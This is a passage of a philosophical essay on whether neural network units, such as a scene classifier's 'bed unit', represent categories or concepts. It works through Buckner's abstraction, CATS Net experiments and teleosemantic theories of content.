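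Gauker proposes that perceptions, instead of involving concepts, are like marks in a space where more similar perceptions lie closer together. The marks for dogs may lie closer to one another than to the marks for cats, but on his view this cluster does not represent dogs as a kind. He could therefore accept that a network places pictures of beds close together and still deny that it has abstracted a concept of a bed.

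Machery objects that some perceptual spaces have borders as well as clusters. Listeners treat every "r" as the same sound, and two sounds on opposite sides of a border seem more different than two sounds equally far apart on the same side. The colour categories in the object-recognition network had similar borders. Machery takes such borders as evidence that a system can represent kinds without language, but he agrees that this wouldn't show that perception involves concepts. His view is therefore compatible with what Buckner needs, a representation of a category that is more than a cluster but may not be a concept.

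In *Comments on Gauker's Word and Image* (2015), the philosopher Mohan Matthen goes further, arguing that images present Fregean concepts. A schematic portrait by a Turkish miniaturist fits many men, while a detailed Venetian portrait may fit only one. Each picture therefore has an extension, the class of things with that look, and concepts in Frege's system have extensions. The bed unit would easily qualify as a concept by this standard, because López-Rubio's Definition 2 assigns it a set of pictures. Buckner's standard is higher because it requires that others share the concept and that there be a right answer about what belongs in it, and a set of pictures can lack both.

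### The problem of the general triangle

Buckner wanted to solve an old problem for empiricism. If all knowledge begins with experience, and people only experience particular things, it is unclear where general ideas come from. In 1690 John Locke illustrated the difficulty with the idea of a triangle. This idea must cover triangles with equal and unequal sides, so he described it as "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed this, arguing that nobody could have an idea with contradictory properties.

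His criticism is strongest if Locke meant a mental picture. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Locke and Hume took ideas to be mental images, but *Locke's Abstract General Ideas as Images* lists several scholars who dispute this reading of Locke. Buckner prefers to read Locke as describing something that nobody could picture.

Berkeley and Hume tried to do without general ideas. They held that someone who proves a theorem about triangles thinks of one particular triangle and lets it stand for all the others, paying attention only to the features that matter to the proof. Matthen defends a version of this in which the thinker is indifferent to certain details. Someone who expects a repairman at ten o'clock may picture John arriving, but the thought is about anyone who can do the repair. The expectation is met if Mary comes at ten instead, but not if John comes at half past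 ten.

Both accounts leave a choice unexplained. On Locke's account, Gauker asks, how does the mind know what to ignore? After meeting Peter, James, Mary and Jane, why should someone look for what all four have in common, rather than what the first three share but Jane lacks? Matthen admits that he does not know and leaves the answer to psychology. On Berkeley's and Hume's account, the mind must choose good examples. Someone who pictured only triangles with equal sides might conclude that all triangles have equal sides. Hume attributed the choice to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul". With the title *Empiricism without Magic*, Buckner promises to remove this magic.

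A network's training goal helps determine what to ignore. A network trained to tell bedrooms from kitchens can treat bunk beds and double beds alike, but one trained to tell youth hostels from hotel rooms would do better to distinguish them. This answers Gauker's question for networks, but only relative to a task, and doesn't show that one way of grouping beds is right in general.

### How a network leaves things out

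Buckner calls his solution transformational abstraction. A system changes its representation of pictures step by step until members of a category are closer to one another than to members of other categories. Position, size and angle, which engineers call nuisance variables, make this hard because they vary within almost every category. Buckner borrows a comparison from neuroscience in which each category is a sheet of paper and all the sheets are crumpled together into a ball. The layers of the network gradually unfold the sheets until they are easy to separate.

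Three strips of five pixels are enough to show the basic steps. Higher numbers mean brighter pixels. Strip A shows a bright object, strip B shows the same object one pixel further right, and strip C shows a bright surface whose left edge is out of view.

| Strip | Pixels | After convolution | After rectification | After pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 5, 0, 0, −5 | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 0 |
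| B | 1, 1, 6, 6, 6 | 0, 5, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 0, 0 | 5, 0 |
| C | 6, 6, 6, 6, 1 | 0, 0, 0, −5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

1. **Convolution** here uses a filter that subtracts each pixel from the one to its right, so a large positive number marks a change from dark to bright.
2. **Rectification** turns negative numbers into zero. Only the positions where the filter found its pattern now have a response.
3. **Pooling** divides the responses into neighbouring pairs and keeps the larger number from each.

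As lists of pixels, A and C are 5 apart, while A and B are √50 apart, or about 7.1. Strip A is therefore closer to C, a different scene, than to B, a shifted copy of itself. After pooling, the distance from A to B is 0 and the distance from A to C is still 5. Pooling has removed the effect of the small shift in position but kept the difference between the scenes.

This tolerance is limited. If the object moves one more pixel to the right, the strip becomes 1, 1, 1, 6, 6 and the pooled result changes to 0, 5. A second round of pooling that keeps the larger of these two numbers gives 5 for all three positions of the object and 0 for strip C. In a deep network, filters between the rounds of pooling combine edges into corners and corners into shapes, so later layers can find larger patterns across wider areas. Pooling the responses of filters for the same edge at different angles adds some tolerance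 of rotation. The foot and side views of a bed share few edges, so the network has to learn several patterns and combine them in later layers.

Older networks could in principle have produced the same outputs, but Buckner cites an estimate that convolution finds edges about 60,000 times more efficiently than a traditional three-layer network. Like López-Rubio, he still regards the result as a form of empiricism, because tolerating changes in position helps a network recognize almost every kind of object rather than one particular kind.

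He therefore defines abstraction as a matter of degree. For a given range of classification tasks, one way of representing things is more abstract than another if it is more tolerant of the variation that those tasks require a system to overcome. He doesn't mention convolution or pooling in the definition, so it can also apply to vision transformers.

Buckner's main example is the chair. In a standard test with 20 kinds of object, chairs were the hardest to recognise, and the networks he describes labelled them with 50 to 70% accuracy. But people had labelled the chairs in the training pictures, so they had taught the networks this category. López-Rubio applied the same notion to a category that no one had labelled. Buckner's account gives this extension some support, because he expects the transformations that help with chairs to help with tables and beds too.

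### From the category back to an example

To deal with Hume's problem as well, a system has to get from the category back to particular examples. This is difficult because pooling keeps the size of the strongest response but discards its exact position. The pooled result 5, 0, for example, fits both strip A and strip B.

A real layer has many units, and their combined responses can preserve much of the information that a single pooled number loses. Buckner reports that researchers found the most accessible information about nuisance variables, such as an object's orientation, in the deepest layers of a network. This makes sense because it is easier to tell which way a bed faces after finding the bed. A network can therefore group beds together while keeping information about how they differ.

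Engineers produce a picture by running versions of the convolution and pooling steps in reverse and filling in the missing details. They may assume, for instance, that neighbouring pixels usually have similar contrast, or train additional layers to supply plausible details. One such network drew chairs from many angles and new chairs halfway between two existing designs. Buckner concludes that networks can generate suitable examples of a general category, an ability Hume thought nobody could explain.

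López-Rubio's examples show that networks can go from images to categories and from categories to images, but not that every network with a category can do both. The two kinds of network he discusses each go in only one direction. For example, a scene classifier with a unit that detects beds very well cannot draw a bed by itself. Going from a category to an image often depends on layers that engineers have trained separately.

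### What "subjective" means

In Buckner's phrase, "subjective" means that the representation belongs to one system, not that it involves felt experience. He thinks that even people cannot introspect on the corresponding regions of their similarity space. He compares these regions to a late Cubist painting that captures the gist of a bullfighting fan without looking like anyone in particular.

The pictures and the training goal shape a subjective category, so it isn't arbitrary. If one network's bed category includes sofa beds and another's leaves them out, researchers can measure the difference and trace it to the pictures. But they can't use Buckner's notion to decide which network is right.

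With this minimal definition, researchers can say that a network has a category, find out how it arose and test what depends on it without first agreeing on what a concept is. The experiments on bed units and other object detectors don't require a stronger definition.

### Is the bar too low?

A coin-sorting machine lets each coin roll until it drops through a slot of the right size. In some sense, the machine has a category for each type of coin. If that is enough to count as having a subjective category representation, it is unsurprising that a neural network has one.

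Buckner's definition of abstraction provides an answer. The machine handles very little variation, since a coin's size and shape barely change. A network has to learn from examples to group beds that differ in colour, size, angle and surroundings. The difference is one of degree, but it is large, and the hard part of Locke's problem was explaining how a system could get from handling little variation to handling a lot.

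The objection is stronger against the claim to have solved that whole problem. Berkeley and Hume wanted to explain how people reason about all triangles, not just how they recognise one. A region of similarity space that contains every triangle is not yet the thought that every triangle has three sides. Buckner partly concedes this. He presents networks as models of one component of intelligence and says they may need others, such as a way to formulate explicit hypotheses, to discover mathematical properties for themselves. His notion therefore explains how a system could recognise and depict members of a general category, but leaves much of general thought unexplained.

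A low standard for what counts as a category does no harm as long as readers remember how little it requires. But a reader who accepts that a network has a category in Buckner's sense may go on to credit it with a concept in Frege's sense, and phrases like "emergent visual concepts" make that easy.

### Would agreement make the category a concept?

Fregean concepts are shared, but finding other systems with the same subjective category is not enough to make it a concept, because systems can agree and still be wrong. If two networks both came to rely on an estate agent's logo instead of the bed, they would make the same mistakes.

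People can also agree and be wrong. Buckner mentions that for centuries everyone thought the principles of Euclid's geometry were necessarily true, until Bernhard Riemann conceived of a consistent alternative. If correctness were just agreement, Riemann would have been wrong until he had persuaded enough people.

Sharing a category can also mean more than having similar ones, because people pass categories on. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication*, tested whether networks can do this. Their system, CATS Net, has two main parts. One part looks at a picture and answers yes or no. The other takes a list of 20 numbers, a concept vector, and turns it into a set of gates that control the first part:

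z = x ⊙ g

Here x is the list of inputs to a layer, g is the list of gates, each between 0 and 1, and ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. If the inputs are (4, 2, 3) and the gates for "bed" are (1, 0, 0.5), the layer receives (4, 0, 1.5). Switching to the vector for "lamp" changes the gates, so the same network checks the same picture for a lamp.

Training alternated between adjusting the network's weights and adjusting the concept vectors. The researchers trained 30 networks on 1,000 kinds of object. On new pictures, accuracy ranged from 86% to 100% across the kinds of object, compared with 50% for guessing. With fixed random vectors, the networks still reached 94.4%, about two percentage points less than with learned ones. Learning the vectors mattered much more when the researchers reduced each part to a single layer. Accuracy was then 79.3% with fixed random vectors and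 95.4% with learned ones.

To test communication, the researchers used another collection with 100 kinds of object. They trained 100 pairs of networks separately. In each pair, the teacher learned all 100 kinds and the student learned all but one. A third network, the translator, learned to convert the teacher's vectors into the student's, using the 99 kinds that both had learned. It then converted the teacher's vector for the missing kind. Using only this vector, and with no change to its weights, the student answered correctly 73% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

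This is stronger evidence of shared structure than a comparison of neighbours, because the student could use what it received. The two networks had arranged their categories similarly enough for the translator to find a useful place for a new one. The result does not show that they discovered the categories on their own, because the correct yes-or-no answers came from human labels, which the translator also used to match the vectors. Both networks also received their visual features from a ResNet that had already learned 1,000 labelled kinds of object, including four-poster beds.

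CATS Net forms new vectors without using text, but they stand for categories that people had already labelled. An article on the website of the Chinese Academy of Sciences nevertheless presents it as a way to overcome language models' inability to form new concepts from experience. Guo and colleagues also showed that text can replace the teacher. They trained networks on 99 kinds with vectors calculated from how words occur together in writing, then supplied the word vector for the missing kind. The networks answered correctly 75% of the time on average, about as often as the students in the other experiment.

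The researchers also compared the distances between concept vectors with human judgements of how similar the objects are. The correlation was 0.29 when they averaged the distances over all 30 networks, but only about 0.06 to 0.07 on average for individual networks. Each network's arrangement was therefore largely its own, even though all of them received the same labels from people.

### Does a shared concept require correction?

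If the translated vector for "bed" makes the student answer yes to pictures of sofas, the researchers record a lower score, but the student's behaviour does not change. The people who labelled the pictures set the standard of correctness.

Other experiments allow more adjustment between networks. In *Emergent Communication of Generalizations* (2021), a teacher network sends messages about a set of pictures, and a student network uses them to pick out the right ones. Both learn together, so the student's mistakes change both the teacher's messages and how the student interprets them. But the experimenters still decide which pictures are right. In *CtD* (2026), networks first learn a set of basic concepts and then combine them to describe unfamiliar objects. Here too, the researchers assume that the training data contains such a set, and they leave it to later work to show that a network could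 find one without supervision.

A child, by contrast, can accept or dispute a correction. If she calls a sofa a bed and an adult tells her it is a sofa, she may change how she uses the word. She may also reply that it folds out, and the adult may then have to concede. Both treat "bed" as a word that either of them could get wrong, whatever they currently think.

Requiring this of everyone who has a shared concept would be too strict. A stubborn adult who ignores all correction still has the concept of a bed, having learned it among people who corrected one another. A more plausible requirement is that a thinker must have acquired the concept through such a practice of mutual correction. CATS Net might meet a weak version of this requirement, since its training used human labels to correct its answers about beds.

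The bed unit in a scene network does not meet even the weak version, because training corrected only the room labels. If the unit responds to a white sofa in a bedroom, the response helps the network give the right answer, and training may strengthen it. López-Rubio finds the category interesting because nobody taught it, but that also means it came with no standard for when the unit should respond. If the response to the sofa is still a mistake, something else must make it one, perhaps the unit's function in the network.

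## Does usefulness to the training goal give an internal state a meaning?

A concept is about something, and anyone who has it can apply it to the wrong thing. Someone who takes a white sofa for a bed is mistaken because she thinks there is a bed in front of her, and there isn't. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, says that mental representations are usually required to have conditions of satisfaction, meaning that they specify a way for the world to be and the world may fail to be that way.

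López-Rubio's Definition 2 leaves no room for such a failure, because whatever activates a unit strongly enough belongs to its category. The definition also assigns a unit to the category that activates it most, but those categories come from people's labels. A unit assigned to "bed" would therefore be wrong about the sofa only in the sense that its response doesn't match the word somebody gave it. *Semantics and explanation* (2020) openly adopts this standard, holding that whether a hidden unit means "whiskers" depends on how reliably it correlates with the English concept.

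Causes might provide a standard that doesn't depend on human words. Smoke is a sign of fire because fires cause it, and perhaps a state means whatever reliably causes it. But if beds and white sofas both activate the unit, the unit means "bed or white sofa", and its response to a white sofa is again correct. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) lists this disjunction problem among the major difficulties for theories of this kind.

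Teleosemantics, a family of theories on which meaning depends on function, can explain how an internal state misrepresents something. A heart has the function of pumping blood even when it fails to pump. Similarly, if a state in a frog's brain has the function of tracking flies, it is wrong when a lead pellet sets it off. L'Hôte (2009) considers this explanation of misrepresentation the main advantage of such theories. The frog's brain state got its function from natural selection, so the bed unit would have to get its function from training.

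### What the unit got its job for

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Fred Dretske applied the idea to learning within a single lifetime. On his account, a state comes to mean F in three steps, each of which has a rough counterpart in gradient descent:

1. The state indicates F. Early in training, the unit responds slightly more to pictures with beds than to others.
2. Learning gives the state control over behaviour because it indicates F. Gradient descent strengthens the connection from the unit to the "bedroom" score because the unit tends to respond when that score should be higher.
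3. The state now has the function of indicating F. It means F even when F is absent, so it can be wrong.

The second step fits well. Over many pictures, the weight leading out of the unit grows if the unit is mostly active when the "bedroom" score is too low. A bed in the current photograph triggers the response (what Dretske calls the triggering cause), but the past correlation explains why that response is connected to the label (the structuring cause).

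The first step fits less well, because Dretske's indicator exists before learning gives it a function. Gradient descent also changes the weights leading into the unit, so what the unit indicates shifts as it gains its function. It might first respond to bright horizontal edges and only later to beds. One could apply the three steps again after every adjustment, but it would remain unclear how much of the training should count.

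Whether the unit's response to the sofa is a mistake depends on the training pictures. If none of them contained a white sofa, sofas played no part in giving the unit its job, and the response is a mistake. But suppose the unit responded strongly to 1,000 training pictures: 950 beds in bedrooms, 40 white sofas in bedrooms and 10 white sofas in kitchens. If each picture moved the outgoing weight by the same amount, the beds moved it up 950 steps, and the sofas moved it up 40 and down 10. The sofas therefore contributed 30 of the net 980 steps, or about 3%. Dretske's account leaves open whether 3% is enough for the unit to mean "bed or white sofa".

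Dretske's strict notion of indication makes it harder to say that a unit means "bed". In his sense, a state indicates a bed only if it would not have occurred without one, so a unit that responded to 50 sofas during training never indicated beds. If a loose correlation is enough, the unit also indicated pillows and bedrooms. Godfrey-Smith (1992) argues in *Indication and adaptation* that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation and function fails to produce representation, though he thinks the failure points towards a better theory.

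### What the rest of the network needs

On Ruth Millikan's theory, a state means whatever has to be true for the mechanisms that use it to do their job in the way that explains why they were selected. The frog's tongue and stomach can do their jobs only if there is food, so the state that triggers the tongue means food, even if the frog can't tell a fly from a pellet. The state doesn't have to be reliable. An alarm that is usually false can still mean danger if the few true alarms explain why the mechanism survived. Sofas in the training pictures are therefore less of a problem for Millikan than for Dretske.

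The later layers use the bed unit to score rooms. In a network with only two labels, they raise the "bedroom" score when the unit is active, and raising it is correct if the room is a bedroom. The unit would then mean "bedroom", so it would be an error for it to respond to a real bed in the kitchen of a studio flat, but not to a white sofa in a bedroom.

That result is strange for a bed unit, but it arises partly because there are so few labels. In the network that sorted 365 kinds of place, the bed unit mattered for youth hostels as well as bedrooms. The same response helped with several labels, and what they share is closer to a bed, or to a place where people sleep, than to any one kind of room.

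The later layers that use a unit's output also affect whether the unit is about a particular position. A convolutional unit responds at one place in the picture, which suggests "bed here". But if the network averages the responses over all positions before it calculates the scores, as many CNNs do, the later layers can use only the fact that there is a bed somewhere.

Millikan's theory also accounts for image generators, whose units have no picture to respond to. Some representations direct their users instead of reporting something, and they are satisfied when the users bring about what they are supposed to. A door unit in a generator would mean something like "draw a door here". When researchers switched on door units in the sky of an image and no door appeared, the network failed to carry out an instruction rather than misreporting something.

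*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics can explain what an existing representation means, but not how a system first comes to have representations. Selection can give a state meaning only if something already uses that state in an organised way. At the start of training, the later layers have random weights and make no organised use of the unit. Gradient descent develops the unit and the layers that use it together. Millikan's theory may therefore explain what the trained unit means without explaining how the network first came to have meaningful states.

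### What explains the network's success

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea sets two main conditions for an internal state to have content. First, the system must perform some task successfully across a range of circumstances, and a process such as natural selection or learning with feedback must have stabilised this performance. Second, the state must have a relation to the world that the system can exploit, such as a correlation. The state's content comes from the relation that explains the success.

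A scene network meets the first condition, since it learned from feedback and can name rooms in new photographs. The natural explanation of its success is that one unit correlates with beds and another with ovens, and that bedrooms usually contain beds while kitchens contain ovens. On this explanation, the bed unit is wrong whenever it responds to a white sofa, whatever room the sofa is in. The error helps to explain a wrong label if the room is a kitchen, but if it is a bedroom, the error supports a label that is right by luck.

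This case bears on a disagreement about how to define representation. Harding (2023) proposed three criteria for representation in language networks: a pattern of activity carries information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the pattern can misrepresent. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts versions of the first two but drops the third, arguing that misrepresentation alone does not explain failure. The white sofa in the bedroom supports this, because the network succeeds despite the error. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats misrepresentation as a test that a theory of content must pass, not as something that determines content.

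Network dissection provides evidence about the first criterion and ablation about the second, but evidence for the third is harder to find. After an invisible change to a picture of a ski resort, bed units responded where there were no beds, and the network classified the picture as a bedroom. This looks like misrepresentation only if the units already meant "bed".

Frances Egan objects that Shea's account contains an unrecognised pragmatic element and leaves content with nothing to explain. Both objections have some force here. The explanation in terms of beds and ovens suits people who are interested in rooms, and one could predict every label from a full list of the weights without mentioning beds or ovens. But the weights alone would not explain why the labels are *right* for rooms the network had never seen. That explanation has to mention what those rooms have in common with the ones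 in the training pictures, which is the sort of fact about the outside world that Shea wants content to capture.

### Bed, bedroom or pillow?

Even if researchers knew how the unit responds to every possible picture, they would still not know which of its responses are mistakes. The table assumes that the unit responds strongly to all five pictures and shows whether each response is correct under four interpretations.

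| Picture | "Bed" | "Bed in a bedroom" | "Pillow texture" | "Bedroom" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made bed in a bedroom | right | right | right | right |
| Bare bed in a bedroom | right | right | wrong | right |
| Sofa with cushions in a bedroom | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| Sofa with cushions in a kitchen | wrong | wrong | right | wrong |
| Made bed in a kitchen | right | wrong | right | wrong |

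A fifth possibility is that the unit means only "evidence for the label 'bedroom'", which differs from "bedroom" when a photograph is mislabelled. If a photograph of a bedroom is labelled "kitchen", a strong response is right about the room but wrong about the label.

The same problem arises in biology. Artiga's *Strong Liberal Representationalism* uses the example of bacteria that contain magnetosomes, tiny magnets that align them with the earth's magnetic field and so guide them down to the low-oxygen water they need to survive. The magnets indicate the water by indicating the direction of the field, so they could represent either. Similarly, the unit may indicate a bedroom by indicating a bed, and a bed by indicating the texture of a pillow. Dretske's account gives little reason to choose one of these over another as what is represented, while Millikan's favours the one that matters to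 the users.

Removing information from the network may not settle the matter either. In one method, iterative null space projection, researchers train a classifier to read a property from a layer, remove the direction it relies on, and repeat until they can no longer read the property. Then they test what the network can no longer do. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) reports the criticism that this method fails to distinguish the content researchers have in mind from content that merely accompanies it. If beds and pillows nearly always occur together, removing the information about beds will also remove most of the information about pillows.

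López-Rubio adds to the difficulty by claiming that, for some categories, whether something belongs depends partly on the objects around it. His evidence is that when researchers insert a window into a generated kitchen, the generator often adjusts the wall and furniture to match, and may add reflections to other objects. If the same is true of beds, "bed in a bedroom" is the best of the four interpretations. A weak response to a bed on a beach would then be correct, but it would be an error if the unit meant "bed".

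The evidence does not quite support this. The door units showed that context can affect how later layers use a category without being part of the category. To test a classifier's bed unit, researchers could paste the same bed into a bedroom, a kitchen and a beach and compare the unit's responses. Even if the unit responded less to the bed on the beach, it might still mean "bed" and use the surroundings as a clue, as people do when they recognise a blurred object.

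### Why an output is easier to interpret

Some of this indeterminacy affects any trained network, but it is worse for an intermediate step than for an output. Every training photograph has a label that determines whether the "bedroom" output should be high, so a high output for a kitchen is wrong by a standard that shaped the network. The bed unit, by contrast, gets feedback only through the room label.

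Suppose the correct score is 1 for a bedroom and −1 for a kitchen, and that the bed unit adds 0.3 when active. In a bedroom with no bed, a white sofa activates the unit and the other units add up to 0.6. The total of 0.9 is too low, so training strengthens the unit's response to the sofa. In a kitchen with a real bed, the bed activates the unit and the other units add up to −0.9. The total of −0.6 is too high, so training weakens the unit's response to the bed. If the unit means "bed", training has strengthened a mistaken response and weakened a correct one.

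Over the whole training set, the unit may still become a good bed detector, because most of the beds are in bedrooms. Adding labels such as "hostel" and "hotel room" makes the feedback fit beds better, since responding to beds helps the network predict those labels too. But this works only as far as beds occur with the right labels. Where they don't, training favours predicting the label over detecting beds.

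### The job of the system and the world outside it

Patrick Butlin connects what a part of a system represents to the job of the whole system. A part has the function of carrying information because the system needs that information, so we can infer from the system's job what its parts probably represent. For example, a chatbot that assesses medical symptoms needs accurate information about a patient's rash to give the right advice, so some of its parts probably represent rashes. The training goal of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was to predict the next word, and Butlin argues that this required information about words, not about skin.

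GPT-3 also answered 64.3% of the questions in a trivia test correctly. Butlin thinks the statistics of text explain this better than knowledge of the world does, because true sentences are often common ones. People could use GPT-3 for medical advice, but he calls this an expedient function, meaning one that had no influence on how the system was made. In his view, content is determined only by proper functions, which did have such an influence. His conclusion about GPT-3 does not automatically apply to later chatbots, whose makers also train them on feedback about their answers.

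On Butlin's approach, a network that sorts rooms can represent beds because beds matter to its job. That job could be described as recognising bedrooms, which requires information about rooms. It could also be described as reproducing the labels that people attached to grids of pixels, which requires only information about pixels and labels, just as GPT-3 needed only information about words. The error formula supports the second description, since it contains labels but no rooms. But Butlin includes the maker's intended use in an artefact's proper function, and the builders' intentions support the first description.

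Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), look further outside the system for what fixes meaning. They start from Saul Kripke's view that a name refers to whoever is at the start of a chain of uses, even if the speaker has false beliefs about that person. They remove the features of such theories that apply only to humans and apply the rest to AI systems such as SmartCredit, an imaginary program that assesses borrowers. They also draw on teleosemantics, on which cats represent birds because cats that could do so ate better and had more kittens with the same ability. They use the idea of function to explain how a program's state can ascribe a property to something, as in "this borrower is a high risk".

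This approach works better for outputs than for the bed unit. The label "bedroom" already has a meaning in English, and the network's output might inherit it even if the network often misclassifies bedrooms, just as people can talk about elms without being able to recognise one. The bed unit has no such label. Photographs of beds shaped its weights, and if that history made the unit mean "bed", its response to the sofa would be an error. But photographs of pillows and bedrooms shaped the same weights, so the causal history alone doesn't pick out beds.

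*Alien Contents and Alien Metasemantics* explores the possibility that AI systems have contents unlike human ones, fixed in ways that are also unlike ours. In that case, all the interpretations in the table might be wrong, even if the unit does mean something.

### Training history or present use

Most of these theories derive a unit's function from its past. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), an abstract for a talk at the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP), argues that in AI systems, a unit's function should come from what people design, deploy or use the system to do. Iwan Williams, whom ESPP's *programme draft* (2026) lists as the author, calls these deployment functions. A part of the system has one if that part helps the system do what people use the system for.

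An obvious objection is that engineers have no idea what most units do, so they can't intend the units to do it. Williams replies with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because certain minerals in it form plates that resist fracture. The Romans knew nothing about this, but he argues that forming the plates was still the minerals' function, because it helped the concrete do what the Romans wanted.

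He accepts that functions derived from training also allow for malfunction and misrepresentation. His case rests on a third requirement, that a function should help explain what researchers want to know. People who study the inside of a network usually want to predict and correct its failures at its current task, which may differ from its training goal.

Suppose two copies of a scene network have the same weights and training history. A hotel website uses one to sort its photographs by room, and a furniture shop uses the bed unit in the other to find pictures of beds. Butlin considers the shop's use only expedient and thinks it doesn't change the unit's content, but Williams thinks it can. On Williams's view, if the unit in the shop's copy responds to a white sofa, that is clearly a mistake. In the website's copy, it is still unclear whether the unit means beds or bedrooms, since it carries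 information about both and both help to sort rooms. Present use therefore settles the meaning of an intermediate unit more easily when people use that unit directly.

In the Swampman thought experiment, lightning strikes a swamp and by chance creates an exact duplicate of a living person. If meaning requires the right history, the duplicate has no meaningful thoughts, even though it is physically identical to someone who has them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) concludes that evolutionary history can't be the only source of content. It argues that learning, design and stabilisation can also provide it, so Swampman could acquire content by learning from feedback. On this view, a chance copy of the trained scene network would have no content until it had further training, while on Williams's view it could have content as soon as someone put it to use.

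For the engineers' purposes, Williams has a good case. But López-Rubio wants to explain why the categories arose, and present use can't explain that because it came after they did. If usefulness to the training goal gives the unit a meaning, the relevant function must come from training.

### Meaning for us and meaning for the network

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks denied that the internal states of AI systems had semantic content. Boge grants that newer interpretation methods seem to show such content in deep networks. He doubts that they settle the matter, because people can describe a network's activity in meaningful terms even if that activity had no meaning before they described it. Network dissection, for instance, would label a unit "bed" even if nothing else in the network used that unit.

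This is a good objection to relying on labels alone, but not to teleosemantic theories, which don't depend on anyone's ability to interpret the unit. The connection from the bed unit to the "bedroom" score grew before researchers looked for it, and switching the unit off would have reduced accuracy on bedrooms even if nobody had called it a bed unit. As *Is there a future for AI without representation?* explains, theories like Dretske's treat functions as part of the natural world, not as relative to some person.

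One could reply that people chose the training goal, so the function still comes from them. Dretske makes a similar point about the thermostat, whose metal strip represents the temperature because a designer gave it that job. The bed unit is a less clear case, because people decided that the network should name rooms, but nobody decided that a unit should track beds. If meaning that comes from people doesn't count, the "bedroom" output has a weaker claim to meaning than the bed unit, even though the output's meaning is easier to determine.

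Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of organisms that had to feed and flee, and that it is less convincing for systems selected to produce adequate language. He thinks grounding requires an organism that encounters a world it has some stake in. A scene network is a borderline case for his argument because it takes in pictures of real rooms but succeeds by matching labels, and it has no stake in the rooms or the labels. A defender of teleosemantics could answer that hunger explains why evolution favoured fly detectors, but that a detector's function consists only in having been selected for tracking flies.

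Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, separates two senses of "representation". In the functional sense, an internal state represents something by helping the system achieve a goal, and Duede thinks deep networks obviously have such states. In the relational sense, a model represents its subject by corresponding to it, as a scale model corresponds to a bridge. Duede argues that we have no good reason to think that the units and weights of deep networks generally correspond to individual aspects of their subject. But a network whose parts don't generally correspond in this way could still contain a unit whose function is to track beds.

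Artiga sets a lower standard. He argues that many simple detectors are genuine representations, because treating them that way helps to explain behaviour, guides research and allows for misrepresentation. The bed unit does well on the first two criteria, and on the third if its training is enough to make its response to the sofa a mistake. But if magnetic bacteria can meet this standard, a network could represent beds, and misrepresent a sofa as one, without having a concept of a bed.

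## Is sorting things into kinds enough for having a concept?

Suppose the bed unit does represent beds, and is wrong when it responds to a sofa. It still only helps the network sort pictures, and philosophers disagree about how much sorting contributes to having a concept. Khalidi (2023), in *Cognitive Ontology*, describes two opposed camps. Minimalists require only that a thinker can tell things of one kind from other things and can combine concepts in certain ways, so they can credit infants and animals with concepts. Intellectualists also require language and other higher abilities. On this description, even minimalists require the ability to combine concepts as well as the ability to sort.

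### Knowledge used to classify

Many psychologists would say sorting is nearly enough. They take a concept to be a body of knowledge that people use to classify things, and López-Rubio starts from the same notion. Machery defends a version of this view in *Reply to Barbara Malt and Jesse Prinz* (2010), arguing that the mind retrieves some bodies of knowledge from long-term memory by default. For example, someone who hears the word "bed" may think of mattresses and sleep without searching for them.

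The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes several forms this knowledge can take. A prototype is a set of properties that members of a category typically have, such as flying for birds. Exemplars are stored examples, such as one metal spoon and one wooden spoon. People also use theories about what makes something the kind of thing it is. For example, children reliably say that an animal born a skunk is still a skunk after it comes to look and behave like a cat.

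The psychologists' best argument is that such knowledge explains how people classify things. If people classify things by comparing them with a prototype, they should be slower and less accurate with unusual members of a category, and experiments show that they are.

The bed unit has something much like a prototype. Suppose it receives 4 from a mattress, 3 from a pillow and 3 from a headboard, and counts as active when the total is above 5. Any two features are enough to activate it, no single feature is necessary, and a bed with all three produces the strongest response. López-Rubio says that networks learn regions instead of prototypes, because everything above the threshold belongs to the category. The two descriptions are compatible in this example, since the weights determine the region.

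But the unit has no theory of beds. If someone upholsters a bed until it looks exactly like a sofa, a person who knows its history can still call it a bed, whereas the network can use only the picture.

Machery argues that prototypes, exemplars and theories are distinct concepts, and that scientists should stop using the word "concept". On his view, it would be a mistake to ask whether the network has *the* concept of a bed, because it might have something like the prototype and lack the theory. Even the comparison with a prototype is limited, because people use the same knowledge of beds to plan a move or guess where the cat is sleeping, while the network uses its weights only to name rooms.

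A stronger objection is that people sort some things without using concepts of them. According to the encyclopedia, English speakers can tell "r" from "l" by ear without a representation of either sound that they can use in deliberate thinking. A psychologist could still call the category a concept, but then the word would mean little more than Buckner's subjective category representation. People who ask whether a network has concepts usually want to know whether it has more than that.

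### Does a shared part amount to an inference?

Räz asks for slightly more than sorting. He treats concepts as abilities and does not require consciousness or mental states. On his account, a network must recognise at least some of the things that fall under a concept and represent some of the inferential relations that belong to its meaning, for example that a cat usually has fur.

His evidence for the second ability comes from parts that several classes share. He thinks that using the same fur detector for cats and dogs indicates that a network represents non-trivial relations between fur and both animals. By the same reasoning, a bed unit that helps to recognise both bedrooms and youth hostels would show that the network represents a relation between beds and each of those places.

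This view is testable, and it explains why a unit with a role in several decisions seems closer to a concept than a unit that merely responds to something. However, the network uses the reverse of the relation in Räz's example. Suppose a collection contains 40 cats and 40 dogs, with fur visible on 36 of each. Then 90% of the cats have visible fur, but only 50% of the animals with visible fur are cats. "A cat usually has fur" concerns the first figure, whereas a classifier needs the second, because it has to infer the label from the fur. An ordinary CNN has no connection from the "cat" score back to the fur detector.

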